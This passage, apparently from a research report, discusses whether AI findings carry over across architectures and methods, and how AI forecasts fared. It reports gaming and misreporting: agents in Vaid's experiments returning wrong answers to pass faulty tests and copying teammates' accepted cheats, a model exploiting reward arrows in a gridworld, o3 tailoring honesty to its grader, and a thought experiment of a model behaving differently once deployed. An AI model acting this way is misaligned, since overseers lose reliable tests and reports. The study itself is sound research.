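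A model can also behave well because it has misunderstood its situation. In a gridworld that measures whether an agent resists interruption, Qwen3-235B-Thinking got an excellent hidden score. Çağatan and Zhao read its reasoning and found that it had mistaken the interruption square, marked "I", for an item to collect. It walked onto the square, was shut down, and concluded that it had picked up the item. This result gives us no reason to expect the same behaviour from a model that understood what the square did.

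### Do networks come to represent the world alike?

If different networks form similar concepts, what researchers learn about the inside of one might apply to others. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks' concepts are becoming more alike. A network represents each input as a long list of numbers, and inputs it treats as similar get similar lists. Huh and colleagues found that as vision and language models grow larger, they match more closely in which things they treat as similar, even though one kind learns from pictures and the other from text. They suggest that both are approaching a shared statistical model of reality, which they compare to Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances.

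The lists themselves can't be compared directly, because the numbers mean different things in different networks. Researchers can compare neighbours instead. They take a set of pictures with captions, give the pictures to one network and the captions to the other, and find each item's *k* nearest neighbours in each network:

similarity = average of (neighbours that both networks choose ÷ *k*)

If four of an item's ten neighbours are the same in both networks, that item scores 0.4. With 1,000 items, unrelated networks would average about 0.01, because the expected overlap is the number of neighbours divided by the number of other items (10 ÷ 999).

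*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that some other measures of similarity are much less reliable. They rise when networks use longer lists of numbers, even if the networks have nothing in common. Deeper networks can also score higher by chance, because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks give 144 comparisons, while two 48-layer networks give 2,304.

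To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the pairs, so that a picture of a dog might go with a caption about a bridge, and measured how much similarity appeared by chance. After the correction, the trend towards a shared overall arrangement of items largely disappeared. Different networks still placed the same items near each other, but not at the same distances. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction for picking the best layers could have removed the trend, so they consider overall convergence an open question.

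Even the agreement about neighbours may be rather coarse. Koepke and colleagues (2026) point out that in a small collection, a picture of a car may have few close neighbours except other cars, so both models match it to those. In a larger collection, the vision model's nearest match can be a car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same make of car in any pose. Each match is closer by that model's own measure of similarity, but the two models now agree less.

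Most of this research also concerns networks that recognise or describe things. According to *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026), researchers have barely explored whether models that predict the consequences of actions converge in the same way. Convergence among these predictive models would matter more for an AGI built around planning.

### Similar knowledge, different goals

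If Huh and colleagues are right that every capable network eventually represents the world in much the same way, we would know something about what an AGI believes, but not what it wants. Two chess players can understand a position equally well even if one of them is trying to lose because she has bet on her opponent.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argues that a system could learn an unlimited range of human tasks without acquiring anything like a person's life goals. We tend to expect such skills and goals together because evolution and upbringing gave us both.

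Some evidence suggests that networks are least similar in the parts most relevant to behaviour. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares the internal activity of different language models, both before and after they settle on an answer. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. Gröger and colleagues criticise this measure, among others, so neither number is very trustworthy alone. But network size should inflate both numbers, so it probably can't explain such a large drop.

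This suggests that a tool that detects what a model has understood might work on many models, but a tool that detects what a model is about to do might need to be rebuilt for each one.

### Transformers and Mamba

Mamba, a type of language model, is a good test of how much architecture matters. A transformer can access every earlier token in a text, but Mamba processes the text from left to right and keeps a fixed-size running summary, called its state.

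*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) compared a small Mamba model with Pythia, a transformer of similar size trained on the same text. The researchers used a **sparse autoencoder**, a network that breaks a model's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. One feature might respond to a particular word and another to a broader topic. For each Pythia feature, they found the Mamba feature whose activity correlated with it most strongly over a million tokens. A correlation of 1 means that two features always rise and fall together.

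| What Wang and colleagues compared | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Features from two autoencoders trained on the same Pythia model | 0.81 |
| Features of two Pythia models with different random starting points | 0.76 |
| Features of Pythia and Mamba | 0.74 |

Changing the architecture therefore made little more difference than training the same architecture again. But the closest matches were mostly simple features, such as ones that respond to a single word or punctuation mark. Features for more complex ideas usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. Both models also learned from the same text, so the experiment did not test the effect of changing the training data.

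Wang and colleagues also found that both models have a mechanism for **induction**, which means continuing a pattern that appeared earlier. If a story has mentioned "Anna Petrova" and the word "Anna" appears again, the mechanism predicts "Petrova". In Mamba, information about a token tends to enter the state one position later, which doesn't happen in the transformer.

The components responsible also differ between architectures. *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (2025) traces Mamba's induction to its short convolutions, which mix each token with the few just before it, rather than to its state, the main novelty of the design. When the researchers removed the convolutions, Mamba could still learn a form of induction more like a transformer's on a related task. So the architecture doesn't fully determine where the mechanism is, and a safety tool that monitored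 one component might miss the same process in another.

Other comparisons have given very different results. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) reports that the features of Mamba and Pythia match almost completely, although its autoencoder for Pythia had nearly three times as many features as the one for Mamba, which complicates the comparison. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) reports that only 5% of features transfer.

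Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as the same feature. The second of these papers found that features had a similarity of 0.78 judged by when they were active, close to the figure from Wang and colleagues, but only 0.23 judged by what they did. For example, two features could both respond to the word "bank", while one helps the network choose the next word and the other helps it keep track of the topic. Knowing what a feature does is more important for predicting behaviour than knowing when it is active.

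### Findings that did not carry over

Some abilities depend heavily on architecture. In an experiment in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025), three small networks with roughly the same number of weights saw 16 pairs of symbols and then had to recall the partner of a given symbol. A transformer got every answer right, and Mamba got 97.8%. An LSTM, an older design that, like Mamba, keeps a running summary, got 0.5%, which is no better than guessing. Someone who had tested only the LSTM might have concluded that neural networks of this size can't do the task.

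Much smaller changes can matter too. Transformers use components called attention heads to look up earlier tokens. In the original design, each head keeps its own record of those tokens, but in many newer models several heads share a record to save memory. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) finds that this difference is a better predictor than the number of weights of how concentrated a mechanism for recalling facts is. The mechanism was in the same place for easy and difficult facts in models with shared records, but not in the others. The evidence comes from two model families, Pythia and Qwen2.5, which also differ in other ways, so the shared records may not fully explain the result.

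A finding about one model may not carry over even to another model of the same design. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) cites a study in which two models with different random starting weights learned qualitatively different mechanisms for the same kind of arithmetic.

Later training can also reverse a result. In another of Çağatan and Zhao's gridworlds, an agent is supposed to travel around a track, and it earns a reward whenever it steps onto an arrow in the right direction. They tested two versions of Qwen3-235B, one trained to follow instructions and one trained to reason at length, and told neither the purpose of the game.

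| Version of Qwen3-235B | Average hidden score |
|---|---|
| Instruct | −9.06 |
| Instruct, with as much room to reason as Thinking | −10.2 |
| Instruct, told to complete laps | 21.96 |
| Thinking | 48.42 |

Qwen3-235B-Thinking went around the track as intended. GPT-5-mini, which also reasons, stepped on and off a single arrow, and kept doing so after noting that it was going back and forth. This earned it less visible reward than Qwen3-235B-Thinking (9.43 compared with 24.07). It would therefore be a mistake to generalise from either model alone about whether reasoning models exploit the arrows or complete the track.

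### An AGI made of many systems

Studies of single models might be of limited use if AGI turns out to be a group of AI agents. This route is the modern counterpart to Bostrom's path through networks and organisations.

In 2019, Drexler described one version of this, which he called **comprehensive AI services**. He expected companies to automate more and more of AI research until they could quickly develop a new service for almost any task. The whole system would then be generally intelligent in the sense that it could keep acquiring new abilities, even if no part of it was a general agent with goals of its own. Someone who needed a bridge might use one service to propose designs, another to test them and a third to predict what people would object to.

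Drexler thought specialisation would make individual AI services safer. He argued that developers who optimise a system for one task will tend to leave out unneeded abilities to save money. An efficient translation system, he wrote, will never plan a vehicle's path. He expected services to interact in harmful ways, but thought this would happen so often that researchers would learn to deal with it.

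*Updating Drexler's CAIS model* argues that he overlooked foundation models, which are large general models that developers adapt to many tasks. This omission is a serious problem for the translation example, because a company today may well use a general language model as its translator, and that model can also plan a route. Services built on the same model may share its blind spots, as copies of one emulated person would.

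In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) consider a **patchwork AGI**, a group of AI agents that becomes an AGI without anyone planning it. In their example, four agents produce a financial report. Agent A coordinates the work, B searches for company filings and market news, C extracts the figures, and D writes and runs code to analyse them. A then combines the results into a report that none of the four could have produced alone. With enough agents and a good way to find the right one for each job, the group could cover most cognitive tasks.

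Tomašev and colleagues think economics could favour a patchwork AGI, because the best general model is too expensive for most jobs. It might also be hard to notice. A company can test a new model before releasing it, but a patchwork AGI might appear gradually, or suddenly when somebody introduces a better coordinator. They suggest watching for groups that routinely solve problems no member can solve alone, across a wide enough range of fields.

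Today's groups are less varied than this. Genewein and colleagues note that the specialists are often one general model given different instructions, and that groups gain mostly by working in parallel. They regard it as an open question how much a group of identical models can achieve beyond that.

### Why a group can differ from its members

Genewein and colleagues write that a "group agent", such as a fully automated company, might have beliefs and motives that differ from those of its members. For example, suppose three agents vote on whether to release a program, and all agree that it should be released only if it is both useful and secure.

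| | Is it useful? | Is it secure? | Should we release it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Agent 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the group votes on the two conditions separately and then applies the rule, it releases the program even though two of its three members oppose the release, whereas a direct vote on the release would block it. We could know everything about the three agents and still predict the wrong outcome if we didn't know which voting procedure they use.

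Tomašev and colleagues warn that knowing the properties of individual agents may not be enough to predict the harm a group could do. Agents might collude or fail to coordinate, and it may be hard to establish which one was responsible. They propose safeguards such as isolated markets where agents trade services under rules that people set, and where people check outputs before they affect the outside world. They also want developers to make each agent safe, so they still treat research on single agents as relevant.

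### How cheating spread among agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides the best evidence on this question. It reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that a correct program would fail. Agents were told not to alter the tests or write code that treated the test inputs as special cases, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent could pass only by cheating, usually by making its program return the wrong answer that the test expected.

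Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 that worked for three rounds and shared a record of their submissions. The record labelled each program "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it failed. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

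In the first round, before the record held anything to copy, 33% of the agents cheated. The cheating started because of one sentence in the team's instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, and not because the agents were in a team. When Vaid gave this sentence to agents working alone, 30 out of 68 cheated. When he removed it from the instructions of agents in teams with an empty record, only 4 out of 68 did.

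To find out what made it spread, Vaid planted cheats in the record and changed one detail at a time:

- **An audit.** Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%.
- **A reviewer.** An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record still cheated.
- **A warning.** After an honest agent warned the team about the faulty test, 20% of agents copied a cheat that had no label, but 82% copied one that the record marked as accepted.

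Vaid suggests two explanations. An accepted cheat may act as permission, much as people are more likely to drop litter where others have. It also shows agents a method that works when no honest solution can pass. Both seem to contribute, since the sentence about acceptance increased cheating without providing a method, and many agents copied the method of a cheat that had been rejected.

The results varied a great deal between models:

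| Model | Cheated with no accepted cheat in the record | With one | With three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test. This might not hold for other versions or settings. Vaid notes that *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) found that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

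Cheating could also continue after the bad example was gone. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved on to a second problem with an empty record, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% if the first agent had seen a cheat and 32% if its record had been empty. The example's effect was mostly in the conversation, so starting a new one removed most of it.

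Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and nothing was labelled as accepted. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the rest 2%. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so a bad example doesn't always spread, even in a network where it has spread before.

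Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so we don't know how often this happens in ordinary use. But even though the weights never changed, a developer who tested GPT-5.6 Luna on its own and found that it cheated 7% of the time would have badly underestimated how often it could cheat in a team.

### A finding travels as far as its cause does

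These cases support the earlier argument that a finding carries over to another system if its cause is also present there. Superficial resemblance is a poor guide to whether a finding will carry over. GenProg and a modern coding model have almost nothing in common except that both were rewarded for passing tests, and both found ways to pass without doing the work. GPT-5.6 Luna behaved very differently alone and in a team because it could see an accepted cheat only in the team.

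| Finding | Likely cause | Where we should expect it | Where it may not hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems exploit loopholes in their objectives | An imperfect score and a strong search | Any route that trains or selects systems by such a score | A brain emulation that nobody has edited or selected |
| Transformers and Mamba have many similar features | Learning to predict the same text | New architectures trained on similar text | An agent like Dreamer, which learns from its own images and actions |
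| A mechanism sits in a particular part of the network | Architecture, training and the random starting point | Copies of the same model | Most newly trained models |
| Agents copy a teammate's accepted cheat | Apparent permission, and a method that works | Groups whose members can read and reuse each other's work | Agents that work alone, and some models even in groups |

The causes in the table are the most plausible, but only some have been tested directly, and the cause affects whether a finding carries over to other systems. In the last row, for example, if agents copy cheats mainly because human text has taught them to follow a group's norms, agents that never learned from people might not do it, but if they copy mainly because the cheat works, almost any agents that learn from one another could. Researchers could investigate this by training a group of agents only on their own experience,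 giving them a shared record, and planting a cheat in it.

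## How have past predictions fared when AI's methods changed?

The methods behind language models have changed twice in the past decade. Starting in 2017, transformers replaced recurrent networks, which read text in order and carry a running summary forward. In 2024, developers began using large-scale reinforcement learning to train models to reason. Both changes are small compared with a switch to brain emulation, but we have measurements from before and after each, so we can check how well the old evidence predicted the new systems.

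### How a scaling law works

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's error to its size, data and computation. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the best-known one in 2022, usually called the Chinchilla law after a model they trained:

error = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and the error is the average of −log p, as in pretraining. For a model with 1 billion weights and 20 billion tokens, the formula gives 1.69 + 0.35 + 0.54 = 2.58. With ten times as many weights and tokens, it gives 1.69 + 0.16 + 0.28 = 2.13. The larger model takes about a hundred times as much computation to train, and the part of its error above 1.69 is half as large. The probability that the model typically gives to the correct token rises from about 8% to about 12%.

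All five constants come from fitting the formula to real training runs. The 1.69 represents how unpredictable the text is, so it should be the same for every architecture but different for other data. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) lists estimates from 1.68 to 2.01 for various collections of text. The other four constants can change with the architecture, the data and the way developers cut text into tokens, so anyone who changes one of these has to fit the law again. For example, when Gundlach and colleagues fitted a similar law for computation, they got an exponent of 0.093 for transformers, while Hoffmann's team had found 0.154 with different text and tokens.

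Even a well-fitted scaling law predicts only how well a model predicts text. We can't tell from an error of 2.13 whether the model can prove a theorem, and the formula has no term for reinforcement learning. Genewein and colleagues write that scaling laws have been highly predictive over a limited range, but that simple ones sometimes break down.

### From recurrent networks to transformers

Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs, the most common kind of recurrent network, on the same web text at a range of sizes. They fitted a simpler law to each:

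error = 1.9 + A × C^(−α)

C is the number of operations used in training. The LSTM had A = 39.7 and α = 0.067, and the transformer had A = 86.2 and α = 0.093. These constants give the following errors:

| Training computation | LSTM's error | Transformer's error | How much less computation a transformer needs to match the LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ operations | 5.26 | 4.70 | 7 times |
| 10¹⁸ operations | 4.37 | 3.73 | 26 times |
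| 10²⁰ operations | 3.71 | 3.09 | 94 times |

The largest networks in the experiment had only 29 million weights, so the lower rows are extrapolations.

A forecaster who had fitted the LSTM law in 2016 would have correctly predicted that error falls smoothly as computation grows, but would have underestimated how fast it falls. The forecast would also have become less accurate at larger scales. At 10¹⁶ operations, the transformer looks like a useful improvement, but its full advantage appears only in much larger runs.

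Researchers disagree about how much of AI's progress came from the transformer. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, compared hundreds of published models and estimated that better algorithms had made training about 22,000 times more efficient in just over a decade. They credited the transformer with a factor of about 7, or 20% of the total on a logarithmic scale. Genewein and colleagues likewise attribute most of the efficiency gains to many small changes.

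Gundlach and colleagues tested the changes directly and found that most of the small ones made training less than twice as efficient. They could account for a gain of about 3,360 times at the scale of 2023:

352 (LSTM to transformer) × 3.7 (a better balance of size and data) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,360

The transformer accounts for 72% of this gain on a logarithmic scale. With only 10¹⁶ training operations, the total gain could be as small as 20 times. These figures are very sensitive to the measured exponents. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% larger or smaller, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860 times, even if the researchers had measured the small-scale errors exactly.

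If Gundlach and colleagues are roughly right, progress depends on rare changes in architecture more than smooth trends suggest, and small experiments might not reveal which changes matter. They raise the possibility that an algorithm could do worse than its rivals at small scale but better at large scale. New architectures have mostly failed to beat transformers in small trials, but this is only weak evidence that none of them will beat transformers at large scale.

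### Did reasoning models break the trend?

The change in 2024 is a better test, because by then people were measuring what models could do as well as how well they predicted text. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the difficulty of a software task by how long a skilled person takes to complete it. It then fits a curve to each model's results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^s)

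Here t is the time a person needs for the task, s is how steeply success falls on longer tasks, and h is the **time horizon**, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If s is 1, a model with a four-hour horizon succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures task difficulty, and that AI agents usually finish several times faster than a person would.

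METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports how quickly the best models' horizons doubled over three overlapping periods:

| Models included | Doubling time | Equivalent growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 7 times |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

If horizons had doubled every 196 days from the original GPT-4's 3.5 minutes in March 2023, Claude Opus 4.5 would have had a horizon of just under two hours when it was released in November 2025. METR measured 5 hours 20 minutes, with a confidence interval from about 3 to 12 hours. The old trend correctly predicted exponential growth, but the growth was faster than it predicted.

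People who expected the new method to matter a great deal weren't always more accurate. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt recalled seeing fairly compelling arguments that progress would be very fast because companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning, which might have meant a time horizon of eight hours by August 2025. METR estimated at the time that GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of a little over two hours. Greenblatt concluded that progress was perhaps 50% faster than its historical rate, with no very large jumps.

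The Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, shows a similar change. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* (Epoch AI, 2025) estimated that the best score rose by about 8 points a year until roughly April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated a rise of about 14 points a year over the previous two years. That November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, five points above the previous record and ahead of the trend, according to *The Epoch Brief*.

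Other improvements probably contributed along with reasoning models, because the index began to rise faster about five months before OpenAI released an early version of o1. The estimated date could be wrong by that much, though, or companies may already have been doing more reinforcement learning.

Part of the change in time horizons may also come from how METR measures them. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. A model can therefore go from 3 minutes to 30 with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models were passing through this range in 2024, which would make progress after that date look faster than it was. However, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler,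 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The horizons themselves were much less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could make them too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

By 2026, METR was running out of tasks that were difficult enough, and it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. That November, an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker on tasks that needed judgement. The models also designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff judged useful.

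This is roughly what we would expect from how the new method works. Reinforcement learning needs a score, and a program can score code or a calculation far more easily than a research idea. Someone who knew in 2024 that developers were about to rely on checkable rewards could have predicted that progress would speed up and where it would be fastest.

AI's methods are changing again, because AI now does much of the work of improving AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on unusual access to the company, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises the assessment as finding that capabilities have been advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times,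 and that AI's own research is probably responsible for most of the increase. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, attributes some of the recent speed-up to reinforcement learning, which made progress easier for a given amount of research. He adds that research could still slow down if the benefits of the best new algorithms appear only in ever larger training runs.

### Forecasts and results

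In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd checked what various groups had predicted about AI over the previous 18 months. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) includes these results:

| Forecast | Who made it | Predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
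| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | Todd | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | Most forecasters | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters, who have strong records on world events | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
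| AI solves a major open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | Over 1,000 AI researchers, in December 2024 | About 2054 | September 2026 |

The last forecast was wrong by about 28 years. The problem AI solved concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Todd himself had given such a result only a 7% chance by the end of 2027. It was mainly company leaders who were too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now.

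Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had to revise a forecast within two months. In January 2026 she predicted that the best time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with 40 hours near the top of her range. In February, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she had raised her guess to more than 100 hours, if anyone could still measure it. She also wondered whether a time horizon would still make sense at that length, because people usually divide months-long projects into smaller tasks.

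Forecasters were making this kind of mistake before the method changed. In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasts of AI performance on four benchmarks. He reported the results in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022). The forecasters expected a score of 12.7% on a test of competition mathematics by June 2022, but the best model scored 50.3%. That model was a transformer pretrained on a lot of mathematical text, so the higher score was not due to a new paradigm. Progress was slower than forecast on another benchmark, which tests how well image classifiers resist deliberate attacks.

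The change in method had a clearer effect on scores in tests of abstract reasoning. In the ARC-AGI tests, designed by the researcher François Chollet, a system must work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. On the original version, the best general-purpose language models went from 0% in 2020 to about 5% in early 2024. In December 2024, a version of OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length, scored 76%. Extrapolating from pretrained models alone would have missed this jump.

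Scores on the later versions of ARC-AGI also rose quickly. In *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), Chollet and colleagues reported 3% for o3, and by November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%. ARC-AGI-3 puts the system in small interactive worlds without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every world and the leading models scored below 1%. Eight months later, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3%, according to Mowshowitz's two reviews of the models. Astra scored 100% with software adapted to OpenAI's models, so scores still depend partly on how the model is connected to the test. Sarma and colleagues observed that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, and these two versions took less time than that.

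### Was the method, the pace or the benchmark to blame?

Todd's biggest errors were about pace. In early 2025, he named four sources of progress: pretraining, reinforcement learning, more computation when a model is used, and better software for agents. All four have kept working. But he didn't know whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a number halfway between the old trend and the new one.

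He also misread how benchmark scores rise. A model that goes from 2% to 4% has doubled its score, so Todd now treats this as a step as large as one from 10% to 20%. A simple model shows why the middle of a benchmark can pass so quickly. Suppose that the odds of solving a problem increase tenfold each year:

odds = chance of success ÷ chance of failure

Starting from 3%, the score would be 24% after one year, 76% after two and 97% after three. Underlying progress is steady in this model, but a forecaster who looked only at the first score might expect the benchmark to stay difficult for decades.

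The forecasts about AI in mathematics also involved a mistaken assumption about what the method could do. Todd had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and finding new ideas. A better estimate of how fast the method would improve would not have corrected that assumption.

Some people make the opposite mistake and assume that benchmark scores show how well AI does ordinary work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that top Epoch AI's index, met the standard it expects of an employee. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal use of AI. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's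 figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

Naam's comparison is consistent with METR having measured its tasks correctly, because those tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, whereas a company's work often depends on knowing what colleagues want and what they have already tried. METR warns against treating an eight-hour horizon as eight hours of a professional's normal work. So Todd and Naam could both be right, since people can underestimate how quickly models improve on tests and overestimate how much those improvements help at work.

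The forecasters made these large errors even though they knew which companies would build the systems and roughly how, and were looking only one or two years ahead. Sarma and colleagues add that the field still has too few resolved forecasts to tell which forecasters are well calibrated. We should be much less confident in predictions about the abilities of an AGI built by a method nobody has tried.

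### What earlier writers expected AI to do

Predictions about how AI would behave are harder to score, because few came with dates or numbers. Before 2015, the best-known warnings were about machines that do exactly what we ask rather than what we want. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), imagined a device that grants wishes by changing probabilities. Someone asks it to get their mother out of a burning building, and the building explodes, throwing her out. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes an AI that has the goal of making us smile and achieves it by paralysing our faces.

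Today's language models usually interpret a request to get your mother out of a burning building as a request to get her out alive. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that this kind of understanding should change the minds of people at MIRI. He read them as saying that it would be very hard to specify human values in a form a machine could use. GPT-4 could already distinguish good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person could. Developers could read its judgements and, in principle, use them to evaluate another system's plans. So one part of the alignment problem looked easier than people at MIRI had expected.

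Much of the dispute was about whether MIRI had expected a superintelligence to be too stupid to understand us, although Barnett had not claimed this, nor had he claimed that alignment was solved. Yudkowsky and his colleague Rob Bensinger replied that they had always expected a very intelligent system to understand human values, and that the difficulty was getting it to care about them. Bensinger had made this argument ten years earlier in the essay *The genie knows, but doesn't care*. Yudkowsky later added a note to his story about the burning building, explaining that its point was how much information our wishes contain, not that an AI could not learn it.

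*Superintelligence* largely supports them on this. Bostrom writes that the AI may well understand that its programmers didn't mean paralysed faces, but that its goal is to produce smiles, not to do what they meant.

But Barnett has a good point about the order of events. Bostrom worried that an early AI would be too simple to represent anything as complicated as human happiness, and that by the time it could, it might be powerful enough to stop anyone from changing its goals. GPT-4, however, could discuss happiness in detail while its developers could still retrain it. Because language models learned from human writing before anyone trained them to pursue goals, developers have an opportunity Bostrom didn't expect, to shape the goals of an AI that can already represent ideas like happiness.

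Another reply to Barnett is that a judge may be reliable in ordinary cases but fail when a powerful system searches for its mistakes, just as other imperfect scores have loopholes that a strong search finds. GPT-4's good answers to ordinary moral questions are weak evidence of how well it would hold up against such a search.

Neither side has proved clearly right. The warnings seem least accurate about how we would talk to machines, because they described people stating a goal in a few words or lines of code. They seem more accurate about training, where developers still have to turn what they want into a score that systems can exploit. The experiment on o3's honesty also fits the replies to Barnett, because the model could identify what honesty required but didn't always act on it.

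### Combining trends with thought experiments

In January 2022, before ChatGPT existed, Steinhardt argued in a series of essays called *More Is Different for AI* that neither current trends nor philosophical arguments were enough to predict how AI would behave. The title comes from the physicist Philip Anderson, who argued that large collections of simple parts can behave in ways that the parts do not. For example, uranium starts a chain reaction only when enough of it is in one place.

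Steinhardt thought machine learning had already produced surprises of this kind. Larger language models had become able to learn a new task from a few examples in their instructions, although nobody had trained them specifically to do that. He therefore expected more abrupt changes, which we would miss if we only extended existing graphs. He suggested comparing future systems with several things we partly understand, which he called anchors:

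- Current machine learning shows what systems do now and how quickly they are improving.
- Humans show what a system with more general abilities might do.
- Thought experiments about ideal agents show what might happen if a system became very good at pursuing a goal.

Each of these can mislead us. Thought experiments leave out most details of real systems, so Steinhardt trusted them more to identify possible problems than to predict their exact form. He also argued that experimental findings often generalise surprisingly far, even across abrupt changes, if researchers think carefully about which part of a finding should generalise and what might stop it.

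One of his examples can now be tested. He described a system that has its own goal and understands that it is in training. It might do what its developers want during training, then behave differently once they deploy it. Nothing in the trends of 2022 pointed to this. The late version of o3 did something similar when it adjusted its honesty to what it had learned about the grader. But nobody has shown that o3 was protecting a long-term goal of its own, and the model that Anthropic deliberately trained to seek reward showed no sign of one. So he was right that a model might respond to its training process, but his explanation of why may be wrong for these models.

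Steinhardt's approach would also have helped predict the effects of the change in 2024. The trend in time horizons gave the right general shape, and thinking about what an agent does when training rewards results would have suggested more attempts to exploit the reward. Neither could have given the new doubling time, which people had to measure.

### Laws that count computation

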